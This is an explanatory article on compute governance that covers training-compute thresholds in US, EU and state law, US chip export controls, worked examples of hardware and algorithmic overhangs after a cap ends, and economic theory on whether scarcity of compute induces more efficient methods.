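# Overhangs created by compute caps, compute thresholds and chip export controls

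## What is being limited: training compute, chips and access to them

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, and governments have introduced rules tied to it since 2022. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union and several US states impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Researchers have also proposed caps on the size of training runs. A recurring objection is that such limits delay AI capabilities without preventing them. Chips and methods keep improving while a limit is in place, so AI may advance suddenly once it ends. An overhang is the capability that developers could reach quickly with existing chips or methods if a government lifted a restriction or somebody evaded it.

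Governments limit compute because it is easier to control than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives four reasons. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy or run unnoticed. A seller can withhold chips, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and operations. Very few companies make the chips or the machines used to manufacture them.

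### Training compute and effective compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters using data, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, which has a confusingly similar abbreviation (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

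More training compute generally produces a better model, and the improvement is fairly regular. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the compute used in a training run to the model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers have acted on this by using much more compute. According to Heim and colleagues, the training compute of notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to about early 2024.

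A model's capability depends on how much compute is used to train it and how well the training methods use that compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, and better model designs, data and training recipes all raise it. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. It is the amount of compute the base year's methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model.

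Suppose one lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using the methods of the base year, so its effective compute is also 10^26 FLOP. A second lab, which is not allowed to buy the best chips, has only 10^25 FLOP but uses methods that are four times as efficient, so its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second lab has a tenth of the first lab's physical compute but 40% of its effective compute.

Either lab could now advance suddenly. If the second lab obtained the chips, it could run its methods on 10^26 FLOP and reach an effective 4 × 10^26, ten times its previous level. This potential is a hardware overhang, the part of an overhang that comes from existing chips that a rule keeps out of use for a given purpose. If the first lab learned the efficient methods, it would reach the same level without new chips, a fourfold rise. This potential is an algorithmic overhang, which comes from efficient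 methods that nobody has yet applied at the largest available scale.

The example assumes that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, which may not be true. It also leaves out the fact that ten times the effective compute does not give ten times the capability, because under the scaling laws each further gain in performance requires more compute than the one before.

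### What each restriction leaves free

A compute cap forbids using more than a set amount of compute for a run, a purpose or a period. Most caps so far are only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys several, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" under which tamper-proof chips would stop by themselves after a set number of operations. No such chip is ready, and one estimate cited in the paper is that development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough of the world's chips had the mechanism. For now, a cap would have to rely on inspections and developers' reports.

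An overhang depends on what a cap does not forbid. A ceiling on the size of a single training run leaves developers free to buy more chips, train many smaller models, serve customers with existing models and look for more efficient methods. They can openly accumulate the means for a larger run while the run itself stays illegal. A cap on something else would leave different activities unrestricted. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that on 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI, along with emergency shutdown powers and mandatory outside oversight. Such a cap would affect how a lab does its research, whatever the size of its runs.

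A compute threshold, like a cap, is set as a number of FLOP, but developers may lawfully exceed it if they meet legal duties such as testing and paperwork. A threshold can therefore hold back capability only if these duties are burdensome enough that developers choose to stay below it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using thresholds as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

An export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Because it restricts only some buyers, the frontier of AI keeps advancing elsewhere while the restricted country falls behind in chips. Labs in that country can still use the chips they already own, buy domestic ones, rent computing abroad where the rules allow it, and work on their methods. The controls create a compute gap, which is the ratio of the AI compute available to US firms to that available to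 Chinese firms. Any overhang is then regional, and consists of what the restricted labs could do with chips that others already have.

### The legal thresholds

The United States set the first compute threshold in law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if their internal network was fast enough. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. State legislators borrowed the 10^26 threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

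| Law | Threshold (training compute) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
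| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers also a public safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Public safety protocols from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is the lowest and the least rigid. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may challenge the presumption in the same notice by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.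 This power is useful because compute is only a proxy for capability. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary, but it sets no formula or date. The same number of FLOP produces more capability every year, so a model just under the threshold in 2026 can do far more than one just under it could when legislators chose the figure. In other words, a fixed threshold rises when measured in effective compute. The figure was still 10^25 in the version of 27 July 2026, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), in its update of October 2026, puts the start of enforcement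 at 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A lab therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting one model's training into stages. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides.

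Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act uses the same two tests as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026 with a law that shares their scope and definitions but also requires audits by an independent third party (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

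None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. They also rely on developers to report their compute honestly. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

### The US chip controls

Export rules apply to hardware before anyone trains a model on it, so they need a measure of the chip itself. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. A chip can perform more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models from 2023 on, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit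 operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits it performs half as many operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

An H100 running at full speed performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, ten thousand of them would take 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, to reach the 10^26 threshold in the table. Real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed, so they take proportionally longer.

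The controls have changed direction more than once:

- October 2022: The Commerce Department began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The rule caught chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links.
- October 2023: The department dropped the test for links and set the main line at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A further test, of performance relative to the area of the chip, caught some chips below that line.
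- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and gave many countries a quota of chips. The standard quota was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.
- April to December 2025: The new administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then allowed them again, and in December agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.
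- November 2026: A rule on remote access dealt with chips that customers use over a network without importing them.

In June 2026 the US government also applied export controls to models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

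The US government has this leverage because American firms design nearly all the relevant hardware. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Beyond Chips*, a policy analysis by the American Action Forum, a US think tank. *Beyond Chips* predicts that the controls will slow China's progress but not stop it, just as Western controls during the Cold War delayed their targets' acquisition of technology without preventing it.

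Whether a delay from limiting compute is worthwhile depends partly on two questions. The first is whether lifting or evading the limit would bring, within months, advances that would otherwise have arrived over years. The second is whether the limit leads developers to find efficiency gains that they would have found later, or not at all, with plentiful compute. Heim and colleagues argue that efficiency gains let more actors reach any given level of capability, but that the few with the most compute will still build the most capable models as long as larger training runs keep improving capability. If scarcity does speed up the search for efficient methods, those few can use the methods too.

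## When a limit stores up capability for later

The argument that a compute limit leads to a sudden advance later has four premises: usable chips keep accumulating while the limit is in force, methods keep improving, the limit ends abruptly because a government lifts it or somebody breaks it, and developers can quickly use the accumulated chips for one project. If all four are true, capabilities that would have arrived over several years arrive within months, and safety researchers and governments have less time to deal with each new level of capability.

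*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the restriction suddenly ends or fails and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of progress. In one, the possible level of AI keeps rising during a pause and labs jump up to it afterwards. In the other, labs resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them two years behind permanently. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but says he does not know where. Whether a leading lab that pauses alone keeps its lead also depends on whether it can catch up afterwards.

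### A three-year cap in numbers

Suppose a government caps training runs at the size of the largest run so far for three years. Meanwhile, the leading developer's chip supply triples every year, and so does algorithmic efficiency. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level when the cap began.

| Years since the cap began | Largest permitted run | Largest run without the cap | Jump if the cap ends now |
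|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 times |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 9 times |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 27 times |

Capability rises throughout the cap. After three years the permitted models use the same physical compute, but better methods have increased their effective compute 27-fold. When the cap ends, the developer can use 27 times as many chips with those methods, which increases effective compute another 27-fold.

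The jump at release comes entirely from the chips, because developers have already applied the better methods to the permitted models. If efficiency had grown only twofold a year, the permitted models would have gained a factor of 8, and the jump would still have been a factor of 27.

Without a cap, effective compute in this example grows ninefold a year, so a 27-fold jump is a year and a half of progress at once. If the cap slows chip growth to 1.5 times a year, the jump shrinks to about 3.4-fold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or less than seven months of progress.

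Threefold annual growth is a round number, and two published estimates are lower. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until December 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's compute stock grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At either rate, a three-year limit would store up a roughly 11-fold jump. A developer could make the first training run after the limit even larger by taking chips away from other work.

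### Whether chips keep accumulating

A limit on AI may also reduce investment in chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause in large training runs would lower demand for nearly everything AI progress depends on, including chip research, new factories and skilled staff. It cites the chip shortage of the time, when manufacturers had expanded cautiously despite a boom. They would probably be even more cautious if their largest customers could not use the newest chips for bigger models.

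A reader called Logan replied to the post with a much larger estimate for a three-year pause. Logan reasoned that Nvidia's graphics cards had improved fourfold in one generation, so three more generations would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Similar gains in algorithms would raise that to 4,096 times, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000 times.

This figure is too high as an estimate of the jump. It is based on three generations of cards in three years, although the last one had taken Nvidia two years. It also includes gains from algorithms, which would not be stored up under a cap on only the largest runs, because developers would apply those algorithms to smaller models straight away. Removing the factor for algorithms leaves about 500.

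The two sides disagree mainly about who else buys chips. Logan stresses that companies would still want chips to run existing models, and another reader estimated that a cap on only the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. Jeffrey Heninger's general rule in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) is that an input is more likely to keep improving during a ban if the banned activity is a small part of the input's market. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for TPUs, Google's AI chips, so a halt to all AI work would greatly reduce investment in chips. A cap on the largest training runs would reduce it much less, as long as serving customers remains profitable.

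### Whether methods keep improving

Researchers can work on efficiency under most proposed limits, and even a complete stop to training would leave them some room. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, considers a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The group warns that people would still find more efficient ways to run models, and that companies might generate training data before the rule began and use it later.

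Progress on methods could still slow. Stein-Perlman notes that some improvements become available, or worthwhile, only at large scale. A lab barred from training large models could miss these. When the cap ends, the lab can use its idle chips but not methods it hasn't discovered. He also doubts that labs would find more methods merely because they could not scale up. He asks why, if their staff could easily have made more algorithmic progress, they were not already doing so.

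### Whether the limit ends abruptly

The chips a limit leaves idle matter only if the limit ends or someone can evade it. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a ceiling on training compute might end suddenly. It could expire, or a condition for ending it could be met. A government could repeal it after a change of opinion or a foreign breakthrough, or a court could strike it down. Evasion also gets easier over time as total compute grows, because inspectors have more places to watch for a run of any given size.

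Heninger thinks temporary bans rarely end abruptly. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is about to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Governments also tend to keep some restrictions when they lift a ban. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

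US policy on AI compute has been less stable than this. The government dropped the federal compute threshold, the AI Diffusion Rule and the ban on selling H20 chips to China, each within 15 months of introducing it.

Growth in compute can itself cause an international agreement to break down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries comply, but their stocks of compute double every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap would be the same.

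The leader therefore has less and less time to respond to cheating, and both sides must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this to month 31.8. These dates are only illustrative, because the inputs are judgements taken from a scenario, but in general a larger stock of unused compute leaves less time to respond to a breach.

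### Whether developers can use the chips quickly

Labs learn from building one model how to build the next. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he does not know by how much. He suggests asking how much weaker a model trained in 2018 would have been than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, if both had used the same compute. Successive models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and help with research. A developer that has spent three years under a cap has had less of all this, so it is less likely to catch up fully.

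The need to have chips in one place is a smaller obstacle. About 99% of AI compute is already in large data centres, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of AI Futures Project's proposals. A company that owns such centres could reassign chips from customers to training without moving them. Developers cannot easily combine chips scattered across many sites. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

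The stored chips can also run existing models. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* pointed out that GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 graphics chips for training but only about 8 to run. A cap on training therefore leaves enough hardware to run a very large number of copies, and if the copies can do AI research, more chips mean more researchers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly concludes that if powerful AI is near, pausing improvements in software efficiency can greatly raise the maximum speed of later progress, because developers start with enough hardware to run more AI researchers.

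The most extreme estimate of this effect concerns Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. AI Futures Project proposed it in *AI 2040* (2026). Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) objects that the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

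Plan A would also create an algorithmic overhang. Companies would publish their new methods and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden methods at once. The run-size cap in the worked example doesn't create this overhang, because it lets developers use every method they find.

Some work takes time however many chips are available. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gave the example of an experiment that takes a week to produce results, even with extra compute. To fit a year into a day, AI researchers would have to get around nearly every such delay at once, without time to test their solutions. The figure of 600 is therefore hard to believe. It also depends on extending the fivefold rule to a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, far beyond anything developers have experienced.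 A smaller acceleration remains plausible, and AI Futures Project itself warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff after an agreement dissolves.

How much an overhang matters depends on how long the last stages of AI development would take without a pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who fear an overhang usually expect only a couple of years. If they are right, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for safety researchers to lose much working time.

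### Pauses in other technologies

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for the same pattern, in which an outside event stops progress, the technology's main input keeps improving, and progress then returns rapidly to its old trend.

He found one partial case, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them from the late 1950s. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. The graph for optical cables matches the pattern more closely, but a technical difficulty within the field caused that pause. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, someone suggested the US navy between the world wars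 as another possible case, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the pattern.

Heninger concludes that an overhang should not be the default expectation for AI. A reader of his AI Impacts essay objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause. The land speed record fits that objection, because cars needed better engines and the aircraft industry paid to develop them. Catching up was rare in Heninger's data, but it did occur where the key input had other buyers, as AI chips would under a narrow cap.

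### Four kinds of limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide ban on training runs above a critical amount of compute. A cap on single runs is the kind most likely to lead to a sudden jump when it is lifted, because developers can still buy chips and look for better methods while it is in force. The jump is as large as the growth in chips (27 times in the worked example), unless the cap rises each year.

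**A cap on all research compute.** One option from AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities research. If a company would otherwise use half its compute for capabilities research, ending the rule would increase its compute for that research tenfold at once.

Methods would probably improve more slowly under such a cap, although *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even very strict caps would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued. Suppose efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, while the compute available from chips still triples. When the cap ends after three years, a developer's effective compute jumps to 8 × 27 = 216 times its original level, compared with 729 times without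 the cap.

**A limit on chip production.** This kind of limit prevents a stock of unused chips from building up. In the worked example, with the stock of chips frozen, better methods would still raise effective compute 27-fold over three years, but lifting the limit would cause no immediate jump. Developers would have to wait for factories and data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time such projects take. Forethought leans towards starting with this kind of limit for that reason, while allowing software to advance slowly. Its main concern is that adding compute is probably a safer way to raise capability than improving software, because more compute lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read. It also expects that software advances would leak to secret projects, unlike hardware advances.

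When export controls deny chips to one country, chips keep accumulating in others. If the restricted country regains access, its labs can advance only as fast as suppliers deliver chips, and they will mostly reach capabilities that foreign labs already have. Their progress could still be quick. In Gan's two-country model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it has only its own compute, but 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

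### Catching up and overshooting

When a limit ends, AI capability can rise suddenly without passing the level it would have reached with no limit. In the first version of the worked example, the developer ends at 729 times its original effective compute, the same level it would have reached with no cap. In the version with slower growth in chips, effective compute still jumps by a factor of 3.4 when the cap ends, but the developer ends at about 91 times its original level, which is an eighth of the uncapped level and nearly a year behind.

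*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives a similar result for a lab that stops all capability research and later resumes. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so the lab's research capacity doubles only once a year. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

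If the lab pauses for the first 12 months, its larger stock of compute lets it make the same progress in about 11 months instead of 18. It finishes in month 23, about five months later than it would have without the pause. The pause delays every milestone and shortens the time between them. A reply in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) describes the same outcome, in which powerful AI arrives later but the critical period before it is shorter.

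People disagree about whether that is a bad trade. Stein-Perlman considers time most valuable near the end, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Gan finds that the early 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75%, even if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, because the lab waits while its model is fairly safe and then spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab then waits with a more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause also depends on assuming that the danger of each advance grows no faster than the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up could cancel the benefit.

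To overshoot, developers would need something they would not have had without the limit. This is unlikely to be more chips, since a limit tends to reduce investment in them, but it could be better methods. If the cap in the worked example led researchers to raise efficiency fourfold a year instead of threefold, while chips still grew threefold, the developer would end with 1,728 times its original effective compute, more than twice the uncapped level. If the cap also slowed chip growth to 1.5 times a year, efficiency would have to grow more than sixfold a year to overshoot.

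## Whether scarcity makes inventors save compute: the theory of induced innovation

Economists have argued for almost a century about whether scarcity speeds up the search for better methods. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks claimed that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially of methods that use less of the input that has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation.

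In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Daron Acemoglu recounts two well-known historical arguments that scarce labour encourages innovation. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry advanced faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce. Robert Allen attributes the Industrial Revolution mainly to high British wages. Labour-saving cotton machines such as the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where labour was cheaper.

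The usual objection is that a firm wants to cut any cost, whichever input it comes from. Suppose a factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on energy, and an inventor offers it a machine that cuts its energy use by a tenth. The machine saves $4. If the price of energy doubles and the factory uses as much as before, its energy bill is $80 and the machine saves $8, as Hicks would expect. But if the factory halves its energy use with methods it already knows, the bill stays at $40 and the machine still saves only $4. If it cuts its use by more than half, the machine saves less than $4. The reward for saving an input therefore depends on how much users still spend on it after adjusting to the new price.

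### The price effect and the market-size effect

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) makes this reasoning precise by describing two forces that act on profit-seeking inventors. The price effect draws them towards technologies that use the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market-size effect draws them towards technologies that use the abundant input, because those technologies have more users.

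A set of lecture notes, Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, gives the mathematics for any two inputs. For an AI lab, the inputs could be compute (C) and researchers' labour (R):

V_C / V_R = (p_C / p_R)^(1/β) × (C / R)

V_C is the value of an invention that makes compute more productive, and V_R is the value of one that makes researchers more productive. p_C and p_R are the prices of what compute and researchers produce, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. When compute becomes scarce, the first factor on the right rises (the price effect) and the second falls (the market-size effect).

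Which of them changes more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users replace one input with the other. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of compute leads them to use about 2% less compute per researcher. Once research has adjusted, the model gives:

N_C / N_R = k × (C / R)^(σ − 1)

N_C and N_R measure how productive technology has made each input, and k stands for factors that scarcity does not change, such as how difficult each kind of research is. N_C corresponds to algorithmic efficiency, so N_C × C corresponds to effective compute. The table shows what happens if an export control cuts compute per researcher to a quarter of its previous level.

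| σ | Efficiency of compute relative to that of labour (N_C / N_R) | Effective compute relative to effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | doubles | falls to 1/2 |
| 1 | does not change | falls to 1/4 |
| 2 | falls to 1/4 | falls to 1/16 |

When σ is below 1, users cannot easily do without compute. They spend a larger share of their budget on it as it becomes scarce, so inventors concentrate on saving it. Users switch to the abundant input when σ is above 1, and inventors concentrate on improving that input instead.

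Even at a σ of 0.5, better methods make up for only part of the loss. In a variant of the model where each line of research builds only on its own earlier results, the ratio N_C / N_R would rise fourfold and make up for all of the loss. In either version, as long as both kinds of research continue, redirecting research cannot by itself raise a lab's effective compute above what it would have had with plentiful chips. That would require more innovation in total.

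σ for AI research is uncertain. Researchers can replace some compute with careful thought, for example by learning more from each small experiment, but they still need compute to train models. That suggests σ is below 1, in which case scarcity would steer research towards saving compute.

Chip controls also change a second choice, between foreign and domestic chips, which are much closer substitutes. A study by the economist Walker Hanlon, which Acemoglu summarises, suggests how inventors might respond. When the American Civil War interrupted the supply of American cotton to British mills, British inventors patented many more spinning inventions, mostly for Indian cotton, which was relatively abundant but harder to prepare. The inventions made Indian cotton a usable substitute, and worked so well that its price rose relative to other cotton despite its abundance.

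By analogy, a ban on Nvidia's chips should lead Chinese engineers to put much of their effort into making Chinese chips usable. That work can be difficult and valuable without reducing the number of FLOP a given capability requires. The work may also continue after the ban ends. In the model, when two technologies are close substitutes and research on each builds mainly on its own past, inventors stay with whichever is ahead unless a policy intervenes. Acemoglu uses this result to explain why fossil fuels persist. Similarly, a long enough ban could move Chinese developers onto domestic chips permanently.

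### Tests with energy prices

Economists were able to test Hicks's claim using the sharp rises in energy prices in the 1970s. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, collected US patents granted between 1970 and 1994 in 22 fields. Half the fields concerned energy supply, such as solar power, and half energy use, such as recovering waste heat from factories. Popp counted only patents granted to Americans, left out those held by government agencies, and dated each patent by its application date.

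For each field and year up to 1990, Popp calculated the field's share of all successful American patent applications. He then estimated how this share varied with energy prices in the same year and the year before. The estimates also accounted for federal research spending and for how useful the field's earlier patents were to later inventors, which he inferred from citations. Higher energy prices and more useful earlier knowledge both had strongly significant positive effects on patenting. Popp (2002), the published version, reports the same result.

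Patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns, since each invention leaves fewer easy ones to find. Scarcity of compute might similarly produce a burst of efficient methods that fades while chips are still scarce.

Popp's results concern the direction of invention. He measured each field's share of patent applications because the general tendency to patent changes over time, but a field's share can rise without any increase in its inventions. Total American applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, so a field with a steady 549 applications a year would have risen from 1% of the total to 1.7%. The number of applications in most of Popp's fields jumped during the energy crises, but this doesn't show whether inventors produced more overall or neglected other fields.

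A study of household appliances addresses this directly. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), used Sears catalogues and other public data to describe 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They separated three kinds of change:

- Overall progress makes an appliance cheaper and more efficient at once.
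- Directional progress makes it cheaper to add energy efficiency in particular.
- Substitution changes which models manufacturers offer, out of those they already know how to make.

Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of progress, but they changed its direction for some products but not others. They also changed which of the feasible models manufacturers offered. Much of the improvement in efficiency occurred regardless of prices or regulations.

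This suggests two checks on any claim that chip controls led a lab to an efficient method. One is whether the method was new or the lab chose one that researchers already knew. The other is how fast efficiency was improving anyway. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, of the research organisation RAND, wrote in The Wire China in early 2025 that algorithmic advances had halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months for twelve years. At that rate, a lab that needs a quarter of the compute its rivals needed 16 months earlier has only kept up with the trend.

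The response to scarcity also depends on how long it lasts. Newell and colleagues assumed a three-year lag between a change in energy prices and new appliances, because manufacturers need time to redesign and retool. AI labs can change software faster than that, but they still have to decide whether to take on a long project when the rules keep changing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that proposed changes to US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

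If compute per researcher differed by the same factors and σ were 0.5, the larger gap would eventually raise the relative efficiency of compute about 4.9-fold and the smaller gap about 1.9-fold. Labs can buy more of the weaker chips, so the differences in compute are probably smaller. But a lab that expects the gap to close has much less reason to spend years finding ways to save compute.

### Direction and rate

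An export control could lead a lab to put more researchers on efficiency while slowing its research as a whole. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 30 work on efficiency and 70 on everything else. After a control cuts its compute, the lab moves 20 people to efficiency, so that each group has 50. But because the lab can run fewer experiments, each researcher achieves only 60% as much as before.

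The efficiency group's output is still what 30 researchers produced before the control, while the other group's has fallen from 70 to 30. The lab finds efficient methods no faster than before, and its total output has fallen by 40%. But efficiency has gone from 30% of its output to 50%, so an outsider who reads its papers might conclude that scarcity had made it more inventive. If each researcher had kept 80% of their productivity, efficiency research would have risen from 30 to 40 while total output fell by 20%.

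A change in the direction of research can still matter to the rest of the world. If Chinese labs would otherwise have repeated American work, which would have added little to global progress, they could add more with a smaller amount of research on neglected problems. The gain depends on the labs publishing their results and on other labs not finding the same methods soon afterwards.

Hicks's argument leaves out that a shortage of labour also means fewer workers to use a new technology and lower profits for the firms that might buy it. In a 2010 paper, Acemoglu shows that labour scarcity increases the total rate of technological advance if better technology lowers the value of an additional worker, and reduces it if better technology raises that value. Most standard models of economic growth assume the second case.

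The equivalent question for AI is whether better methods make an additional chip less valuable. If every tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same amount to a lab, a more efficient method makes the lab better off but does not change what it would gain from another thousand chips. In that case, a scarcity of chips neither encourages nor discourages labs from developing such methods.

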